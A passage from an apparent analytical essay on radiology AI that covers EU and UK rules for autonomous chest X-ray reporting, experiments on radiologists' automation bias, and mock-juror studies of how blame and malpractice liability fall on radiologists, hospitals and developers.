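When the legislators moved machinery to Section B, they told the Commission to carry over the design requirements, which include Article 14, and four other articles on matters such as quality management and incident reporting, but not Article 26. If medical devices were moved in the same way, the developer would still have to make it possible to override the bleed detector, but no EU rule would oblige the hospital to give anyone the authority and support to do so. The final text for medical devices might differ. The hospital's duty is the one most likely to help the radiologist on the night shift, though most of the public argument has been about what manufacturers must do.

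### ChestLink, a product that reports without a radiologist

The clearest evidence that EU device law does not presuppose a physician is ChestLink, a product sold for use without one. It received its CE mark in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. Its developer, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has belonged to the imaging company Sectra since April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

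beudamed, an unofficial copy of the EU's device database, gives the manufacturer's description. ChestLink reports an X-ray "without the involvement of a radiologist" only if it is confident that the image contains no actionable findings. It never reports a disease by itself, however obvious the disease is. In a Danish test on X-rays from 1,529 patients, AuntMinnie explains, the two possible results were "high-confidence normal" and "not high-confidence normal", and the second is only a reason for a person to look.

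Any mistake ChestLink makes on its own is therefore a missed finding, such as an early tumour, rather than a false diagnosis. A hospital considering it would need to know its false omission rate, meaning the share of X-rays it signs off that do contain something important, for the hospital's own patients.

It would also need to know what "actionable" means. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes the X-rays the application reports as "featuring no abnormalities", which is stricter than having no actionable findings. An old healed rib fracture is abnormal but usually needs no action, and radiologists may disagree about whether a tiny spot in the lung is worth following up. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* lists differences between radiologists among the matters to consider before automating a report.

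ChestLink is in class IIb, which also contains the X-ray machines that produce its images, so the class indicates little about its autonomy. The certificate, as Oxipit quotes it, covers a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting". Despite the phrase "computer assisted", the intended purpose makes clear that the software works alone. The manufacturer did not include a role for a radiologist in that purpose for normal X-rays, so a hospital that leaves those X-rays to ChestLink is using it as intended.

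Oxipit says 32 markets are open to it, but national law in those markets may still bar hospitals from using the autonomous function. A chest X-ray is a medical exposure, so the national version of the Euratom directive applies. If a country requires a practitioner to evaluate each image, its hospitals cannot leave the normal ones to ChestLink. A country could also reserve diagnosis for physicians under its rules on the medical professions, or have its public insurer pay only for reports that a physician has signed. The device regulation leaves these choices to the member states.

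A hospital in a strict country might still install ChestLink and have a radiologist approve its normal reports. That would satisfy the law, but it could be a poor arrangement for the radiologist, who would spend part of the day confirming results that were nearly always right and would eventually sign a wrong one. Requiring a human reader protects patients only if that person reads the image. If a quick signature is enough to satisfy the rule, the radiologist could become a liability sink, which autonomous reporting avoids.

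The AI Act probably won't prohibit ChestLink. The software went on sale long before August 2028, so the Act's new duties cover it only if its design changes significantly or the deadline for public authorities applies. Even then, a hospital could meet the oversight requirement by checking samples of the automated reports and switching the software off if accuracy fell.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, and the British Parliament has passed no equivalent. Great Britain still accepts CE-marked devices, so a product like ChestLink can be sold there with a European certificate. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 also put the Euratom directive, the source of the EU's radiation rules, into British law. They require the employer to take steps to ensure that each patient's exposure has a recorded clinical evaluation. They assign the tasks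 involved to people the employer has entitled to perform them, which is hard to reconcile with a report that no person has checked.

NHS England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision, which is more explicit about the clinician's role than EU device law. But Britain has no AI statute with a provision like Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which requires the hospital to give that clinician enough authority and support.

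## Whether a radiologist can catch the errors the AI makes

Giving a clinician the final decision protects patients only if the clinician can tell when the software is wrong. According to premise 2 of the charge, the radiologist has little power to prevent the harm from some AI errors. Brady and colleagues think that people's grasp of the clinical context makes them more likely to recognise an inappropriate AI output and act on it, but warn that automation bias can prevent this. Several experiments are relevant to the question, although most used mammograms or chest images, and two of the most useful come from pathology.

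### False alarms and missed bleeds

Suppose the example hospital from the first section runs its bleed detector on 10,000 head CTs instead of 1,000, and 5% of them again show a bleed. The software still flags 90% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the scans without one unflagged (its specificity).

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
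| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that are in fact negative, here 950 out of 1,400, or 68%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that are in fact positive, here 50 out of 8,600, or one in 172. Both rates depend on how common the disease is. If only 1% of these patients had a bleed, 92% of the flags would be false, and one unflagged scan in 892 would contain a bleed.

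Each false flag is fairly easy to check, so the difficulty is mostly how many there are. Curtis Langlotz, a past president of RSNA, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage algorithms can slow radiologists down because someone has to track down every detection and decide whether it is true.

To find all 50 missed bleeds, the radiologist would have to read the 8,600 unflagged scans as carefully as if the software did not exist. On average, one in 172 of these scans would contain a bleed, compared with one in 20 before the software sorts them. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that readers miss more disease as it gets rarer. Sorting could therefore make the radiologist worse at reading the unflagged scans even if they never consciously trusted the result.

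The developer could lower the threshold so that the software misses fewer bleeds. If sensitivity rose to 95% and specificity fell to 80%, missed bleeds would drop from 50 to 25, but flags would rise from 1,400 to 2,375, and four in five would be false. The radiologist has no say in this choice, which determines how many missed bleeds and how many false flags they have to catch.

### What readers do when the software is wrong

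In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

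These alarming numbers are a poor estimate of what happens in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The experiment also compared readers' performance with correct and incorrect suggestions, rather than with and without AI, so part of the gap may be the help that readers got from correct suggestions.

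Taib, Partridge and colleagues avoided both problems in *Automation bias in action* (2026). Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the product had missed and 14 healthy cases it had marked. On the cancers Lunit had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

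This is probably the most important result for premise 2. The readers could identify most of these cancers without the AI, so the images contained enough information to find them. They missed more than half when the AI's output was on the screen.

On the 14 false alarms, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that the software marked in three places, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

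Both changes would also occur if the readers simply called fewer cases suspicious in the second round, and the AI round always came second. Something other than the AI could therefore have caused part of the shift, though it is hard to think of anything else that would produce a drop of 32 percentage points among experienced readers in six weeks. The exact size of the drop is also uncertain because there were only 14 missed cancers.

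The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues from this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that readers missed the cancers because their visual search contracted. But a 6% fall in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. It is at least as likely that readers looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless because the software had not marked them.

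Marks do redirect attention, however. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared how 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on the flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps when the flagged area contains the cancer. But if the software marks a harmless speck of calcium on a head CT, the mark could draw the radiologist's attention away from an unmarked bleed on the other side.

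### Whether reading the scan first helps

Having radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI result did little to stop them from following wrong advice in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they saw it after their own reading, they changed their answer to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (34%).

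Reading first therefore gave almost no protection in this experiment. Pesapane nevertheless tells trainees that it is the easiest way to protect against anchoring on someone else's answer. A better argument for reading first is that it leaves a record. In variant (b), where both the software and the radiologist missed the bleed, a saved first impression would show whether the radiologist had seen the bleed before the software's clean result appeared.

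AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers present their results as showing the direction of the effect, not estimating how often it occurs. Half the mammograms showed cancer, and software in use would be wrong much less often than 30% of the time.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the software, cut the two rates to about 18% and 17%. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because the readers always used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians in an earlier experiment who received systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

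Written explanations can make the AI's errors harder to catch. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from a large language model. The better the model's written rationale, the more likely readers were to accept a wrong suggestion. In one case, four of five readers accepted the wrong tumour because the argument for it was persuasive. Expertise reduced this effect but did not remove it.

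Another approach is for the software to flag its own unreliable readings. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes such a system for mammograms, with a sensitivity of 93%. It might help with cases like variant (b), but sensitivity doesn't measure whether radiologists become more careful when they see the warning.

### When readers correct the software

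Radiologists did better in other experiments. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 scans of the brain's arteries, some with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers called the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The groups were tiny, but the result makes sense because a mark shows an expert exactly what to check.

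Readers may also be more suspicious of software than of colleagues. In some breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong first opinion if that opinion came from AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a human), because at the chosen threshold the AI raised too many false alarms for the second readers to offset.

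Counting how often readers agree with a wrong AI answer can overstate automation bias, because some of them would have been wrong without the AI. In a pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and in 93 of those 120 the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the unassisted diagnosis was also wrong, so the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times.

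People and software evidently find some of the same cases hard, which limits how much safety a human check can add. A radiologist who misses 10% of bleeds will overlook only 5 of the 50 bleeds that the software missed if the radiologist's misses are unrelated to the software's, but many more if the software misses mostly faint bleeds. Purely as an illustration, if the mammography figures from Taib and colleagues held for head CTs, a radiologist would overlook about 15 of the 50 when reading alone and about 31 when reading with the software.

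The software could still be worth having. The radiologist would miss about 16 more bleeds on the unflagged scans, but the software would also flag 450 bleeds. If the radiologist caught more than 16 of those, or about one in 28, only because of the flags, the hospital would miss fewer bleeds overall.

There is decent evidence that AI support can improve diagnosis. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, it changed 128 of 500 brain MRI diagnoses, and 104 of the changes were improvements. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, although students' accuracy fell twice as much. A study of clinical use, reported in Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), found that an algorithm helped radiologists detect more brain aneurysms.

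Premise 2 is about particular errors, so none of this refutes it. A tool that prevents more misses than it causes can still cause some, and the patients it harms are different from the ones it helps.

### When the software drafts the report

A draft report may influence a radiologist more than a mark on the image does. A bleed detector that misses a bleed shows nothing, but a draft report may state that there is no bleeding.

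The results so far are fairly reassuring. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,980 X-rays that radiologists at Northwestern Medicine reported with AI drafts in ordinary care. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Reviewers compared 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts and found no difference in accuracy. The radiologists also edited the drafts rather than just signing them. The median number of word changes was 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays, though some of those edits were presumably stylistic.

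Aidoc has released more favourable results from a larger study of its drafting software, First Read. In the preliminary study of more than 20,000 cases, blinded reviewers found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Even if independent researchers confirm these rates, they average over good and bad drafts, so they don't show how often radiologists catch the errors when a draft is wrong.

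*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers catch errors in draft reports. Three readers received drafts for 20 chest CTs, half of which contained one to three planted errors. The final reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without, and the planted errors made no significant difference. But with only 30 draft-based reports, the experiment was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. Four of the authors also work part-time for a radiology AI company. The display highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, so false findings stood out but omitted ones did not, just as a radiologist sees a false flag but gets no alert for a missed bleed.

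Radiologists seem to trust AI drafts more as they use them. In a study of 756 chest X-rays covered by Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the share of drafts that radiologists approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2% during the experiment, while reading time fell by a quarter. The researchers found no clear effect on accuracy. They did not know whether longer exposure would change radiologists' standards for accepting a draft, but a few more years of use may well change them.

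Proofreading does not catch every error. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 reports containing planted errors, such as omissions and confusion of left and right. The readers knew they were looking for mistakes. Senior radiologists caught 89% of the errors, and other radiologists and trainees caught 80%.

### Speed and workload

Part of the time that AI saves comes from the scans on which its misses are hardest to catch. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, includes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The average fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds on X-rays that the AI classified as normal and did not change on the others.

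Spending less time on unflagged scans is reasonable if the software is accurate. But once a hospital sets its staffing levels for the faster pace, a radiologist who reads those scans at the old speed will fall behind. It is then somewhat misleading to call reliance on the software the radiologist's own choice.

Radiologists may not notice that they are relying on the AI. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports on a German study of four commercial chest X-ray tools. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI and four felt more confident, but none of the tools consistently improved accuracy. All five radiologists had six years of experience or less, so specialists might have reacted differently.

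The evidence that time pressure increases automation bias is weaker than critics tend to assume. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 (about 7%). A time limit did not change that rate, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. A time limit in an experiment is also milder pressure than a full shift. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*.

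### Which errors the radiologist can prevent

Premise 2 mostly fails when the software falsely marks something a radiologist can see. If it outlines a streak from the skull as a bleed, a trained reader can look at the spot and reject the mark. Inexperienced readers do this much less reliably, so the premise partly holds for a trainee working alone, and the hospital decides whether a trainee works alone.

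Disease that the AI misses but that is visible on the image is harder to classify. In principle the radiologist can catch it, but the NHS readers caught 71% of such cancers without AI and 39% with it. The product itself was the likely cause of the drop, and neither experience nor reading the images before seeing the AI's output seems to restore the ability fully. Radiologists' reduced ability to catch these errors would justify reduced blame, but it would not excuse someone who barely looked at the slices.

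Some errors are invisible to any human reader. A bleed may be too faint for both the software and a careful radiologist to detect, as with most of the shared errors in the pathology trial. Premise 2 is true of such a bleed, but the software is hardly to blame either, since the radiologist would have missed it. Software that relies on features no human can see is more troubling. Brady and colleagues note that some tools measure textures and pixel patterns that do not correspond easily to anything a radiologist would recognise. If such a tool predicts that a small bleed will not grow, the radiologist can ask whether the prediction fits the patient's history but cannot check it against the image.

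A wrong AI risk estimate can override even a correct reading. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees assessed breast images alongside deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk. They changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly.

Errors caused by drift or a software update are individually no harder to see than other errors, but a radiologist reading one scan at a time can hardly see the pattern. Suppose a radiologist reads ten head CTs a night, and a scanner upgrade cuts the AI's sensitivity to bleeds from 90% to 80%. The AI might miss a bleed about once every 20 nights before the upgrade and about once every ten after it. If the radiologist catches half of these misses, they will notice one every 40 nights before the upgrade and one every 20 after it, and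 could work for months without suspecting a change. A hospital that pooled 10,000 scans from each period would see the number of caught misses rise from 25 to 50. Premise 2 therefore holds for the individual radiologist but not for a hospital that counts these misses.

Premise 2 is true for delay in the queue, as in variant (c), where the scan waited unopened for four hours. Huang and colleagues tested a triage system on 97,651 X-rays without sending alerts. It looked for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Thirty-three X-rays showed a case serious enough for the radiologist to notify the patient's doctors, and the system flagged 24 of them. Its flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes.

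The other nine patients would have waited their turn, perhaps behind the system's 22 false alarms. Radiologists had described the findings in eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, so the delay would probably have affected mainly the less urgent cases. The ninth would have been in the same position as the woman in variant (c), and more skilled or careful reading would not have helped.

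## How mock jurors blame a radiologist who worked with AI

According to premise 3 of the charge, the radiologist gets more blame than their power to prevent the harm warrants. Real lawsuits offer little evidence on this because most malpractice claims are settled outside the public record, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains. Researchers have therefore given members of the public invented cases and asked them to judge the doctor as jurors would.

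### One missed finding, five versions

Experimental psychologist Michael Bernstein of Brown University, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the main radiology experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited "only everyday people", Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, and told them about a radiologist facing a lawsuit. In one case, which 652 people read, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, which 682 read, it was a cancer in the chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment.

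The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the case. They then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff, meaning the patient or the patient's family. The table gives the share who did so, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
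|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the finding too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Much of the blame has nothing to do with AI, since more than half of the participants sided with the plaintiff even when the radiologist had used none. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes an explanation from Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits against radiologists. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, lay jurors can see it for themselves, and it is hard to persuade them to excuse a person trained and paid to find it.

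When the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality, the share of mock jurors siding with the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher than without AI in the bleed case and about 14 points higher in the cancer case. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

When the AI missed the bleed too, the share was 6 points lower than without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. AuntMinnie's conclusion that the AI's miss neither helped nor harmed the defence is a little too strong, because with about 130 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 6.

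In the bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false lowered the share siding with the plaintiff by 24 points, to roughly the level without AI. In the cancer case, the share was only 6 or 7 points lower when participants were told either of the two error rates, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size.

Bernstein thinks people assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it makes mistakes. This fits the result for false flags, but fits the other result less well, because an error rate of 1% makes the software sound very reliable. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such good software missed a bleed, it must have been hard to see. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some participants that the error rate is much higher.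 They should be more sympathetic to the radiologist than participants told 1% if Bernstein is right, and less sympathetic if the other explanation is right.

The error rates also probably did not make the participants better judges. In the example hospital from earlier sections, 5% of head CTs show a bleed. If half of the software's flags were correct, a flag would raise the chance of a bleed from 5% to 50%, which is a strong reason to look again. The participants seem to have taken the figure to mean that the software was wrong half the time, and so discounted its warning. The figure for negative results can mislead too. The example software misses 10% of bleeds, but fewer than 1% of its negative results are wrong, because bleeds are rare. A plaintiff's lawyer would presumably quote the 10% miss rate, and the defence would quote the figure below 1%.

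### Reading the scan once or twice

Bernstein and Baird co-authored a second experimental study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, and ordered a head CT to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug left the patient with irreversible brain damage.

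In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the plaintiff in the single-reading version and 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-reading version.

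The image, the flag, the mistake and the injury were the same, so the extra reading alone accounts for the 22-point difference. The participants' view has some merit, because the researchers had told them that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that their colleagues ordinarily use, and a second look is evidence of care. But a radiologist who looks twice has had two chances to see the bleed. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, reading the mammograms before seeing the AI's advice hardly reduced how often radiologists followed that advice when it was wrong. Double reading may therefore do more to protect radiologists in court than to protect patients.

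The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the plaintiff in the earlier experiment's no-AI condition, so double reading may roughly cancel the AI penalty, though the two figures come from separate groups of participants. AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether double reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the finding. It could even hurt in variant (b), where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed. If the radiologist's saved first reading mentioned a bleed and the radiologist deleted it after seeing the software's clean result, the saved reading would be very damaging evidence for the plaintiff's lawyer to use.

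In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off in which reading a scan twice takes longer but lowers the legal risk. The radiologist who bears that risk may not get to choose, because a hospital that expects forty reports a night has largely decided that its radiologists will read each scan once.

### Whom people name when they have a choice

Participants in both experiments could blame only the radiologist, not the developer or the hospital. Their answers therefore show how much they blamed the radiologist, but not what share of the total blame that was.

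In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that health care organisations are adopting AI faster than lawmakers can regulate it. *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (McCombs School of Business, 2025) reports their prediction that, without settled rules, liability will depend on whom society considers at fault. They expect society to blame the physician, who is supposed to know when to trust the software and when to override it. Physicians often can't know this because they can't see how the software reached its result. Myers compares them to pilots who must design their aircraft while flying it.

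The article is a Viewpoint, a short opinion piece. Its main factual claim is that people consistently see physicians as the most liable party, ahead of health care organisations, AI vendors and regulators. That claim relies on other researchers' work, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). The claim that this will also cause burnout and more errors is a prediction.

Other surveys give the factual claim some support. *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* asked 500 people about responsibility, and they could choose among the professional who made the decision, the software company, the clinic, the government agency that approved the program, and others. More than 80% held the professional responsible for a medical error made with AI. But when asked who should ensure that the program was safe, 46% named the company and 27% the professional. Like the radiology societies,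 the respondents distinguished between a decision about a patient and the safety of the tool. They were answering general questions about mental health care, though, and might judge a particular missed bleed differently.

Radiologists are divided on who should bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a study of AI in facial surgery, cites experimental work in which institutions received more blame after harm involving AI.

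### The double bind

Medical Protection warns that a doctor can face a claim either for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice. This problem may become more serious as the software improves. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* points out that once accurate AI is part of standard care, ignoring it could count as negligence. Critics call this a double bind because nobody knows in advance which recommendations are good.

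The two risks do not seem equal. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults a story about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when he or she rejected it. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

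| AI's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Participants judged doctors who followed wrong advice less harshly than doctors who rejected correct advice. In this experiment, rejecting unorthodox advice from a computer did not protect the doctor, although legal scholars had predicted that accepting it would increase a doctor's liability.

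Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on the medical experts they appoint. All three groups again thought accepting standard advice was more reasonable than rejecting it, and rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as about equally reasonable.

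Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a successful replication, and the pattern is similar, but the effect was much smaller. Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice was 1.9 points in the 2020 data and 0.7 points in the 2023 data. The two teams recruited through different survey companies, so the difference may not reflect a change in attitudes to AI. In the later study, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale for every decision in every group, so the typical participant thought even the least popular decision was defensible.

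A head CT has no equivalent of a standard dose, but the radiology experiment had a similar result. In the bleed case, 73% of mock jurors sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI, and 50% did when the radiologist had agreed with a mistaken one. There is a double bind in that many people would hold either error against the radiologist, but only overruling a correct AI left the radiologist worse off than having no AI.

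This gives radiologists a reason to agree with the software. Baird, quoted by Penn State, worries about patients who must go through extra tests because a radiologist is afraid to dismiss a flag. In the example hospital, about two flags in three are false. Some patients with false flags might be having a stroke, and a doctor who wrongly believed they were bleeding would withhold t-PA. Neither radiology experiment tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false flag, so radiologists could be in a more difficult position than these results suggest.

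The incentive also undermines the main reason for having a radiologist make the final decision. The radiologist's check is useful only if they are willing to disagree with the AI, and these results suggest that agreeing is legally safer.

### From a vignette to a courtroom

Participants in these studies read a short story online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, usually see the image, and discuss the case with each other. It is hard to say whether this would make jurors harsher or more lenient. A defence expert would probably mention the AI's false alarms, which made participants in the bleed case much more lenient. But the jurors would also see the bleed on a screen while someone pointed at it, and Berlin's remark suggests that this would count heavily against the radiologist.

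Most radiology lawsuits never reach a trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* That makes jurors' opinions less important, but they still matter because lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind, as Tobia and colleagues point out. Expected liability can also influence whether physicians follow AI advice and whether hospitals install the software, according to *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2021).

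Colleagues and licensing bodies can also blame a radiologist, but they may be more forgiving than jurors. The German physicians rated the doctor's decisions about 0.7 points more reasonable than US adults did. The physicians came from four academic hospitals and were judging a cancer doctor, so the result may not apply to a medical board reviewing a missed bleed.

### More blame where there was more control

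The AI penalty is weak evidence for a moral crumple zone. It concerns errors like variant (a), which the radiologist could have prevented, so the additional blame may be fair. Jurors would probably also be harsher on a radiologist who ignored a colleague's warning. Neither radiology experiment tested this, so neither shows that people treat an AI's warning differently from a colleague's.

An AI warning is more likely to survive as evidence than a colleague's remark in the corridor, which may leave no trace. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings with the images. This is bad for a radiologist who made a mistake, but it is not unfair in itself. It becomes unfair if the jury sees the one correct flag and never hears about the many false ones the radiologist rightly dismissed.

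For this reason, the effect of the error rates supports the crumple zone charge better than the penalty does. In the bleed case, blame for the same mistake differed by 24 points depending on whether participants knew an error rate. The developer and the hospital can best supply that rate, but many hospitals don't regularly measure it. A radiologist could then face more blame because others had failed to monitor the software. The log of accepted and rejected results that the American College of Radiology recommends would help if the hospital kept one.

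Variant (b) tests premise 3 more directly, because the lack of an AI flag may have weakened the radiologist's own reading, as seems to have happened with the NHS mammogram readers. If so, the radiologist deserves less blame than one who misses a bleed without AI. Participants did not clearly allow for this. But the published accounts give no sign that anyone had told them about automation bias, and the share siding with the plaintiff dropped to 34% when they learned the AI's error rate. Lay jurors may be willing to excuse a radiologist if someone gives them a reason.

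Neither radiology experiment covers variant (c), so they don't show whether jurors would blame a radiologist for a delay in the queue.

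## Who pays when the AI contributed to the error

The mock jurors could blame only the radiologist, but in a real claim the patient's lawyer can also sue the hospital and the software's developer. According to premise 4 of the charge, both have more control over the AI than the radiologist, yet are protected from blame or liability. This is mostly false for hospitals. It is largely true for developers in the United States and in England and Wales, although US federal device law, which people often name first, probably provides only a small part of that protection. New European rules will remove much of the protection where they apply.

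### What the patient has to prove

Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists the four elements of a negligence claim: duty, breach, injury and causation. The defendant must have owed the patient a duty of care, taken less care than the law requires, and injured the patient as a result. Radiologists clearly owe a duty to the patients whose scans they read, and the woman with the brain bleed clearly has an injury, so the lawyers would argue about breach and causation.

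American courts traditionally decided whether a doctor had breached the duty of care by asking what other doctors in the specialty customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, instead defined the standard as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent. Mello quotes the institute's comment that a provider should not be able to argue in defence that "many other providers render similarly deficient care". The change could matter a lot for AI. If most radiologists came to skim the scans that the software leaves unmarked, a radiologist who did the same might be excused under the old test but perhaps not under the new one.

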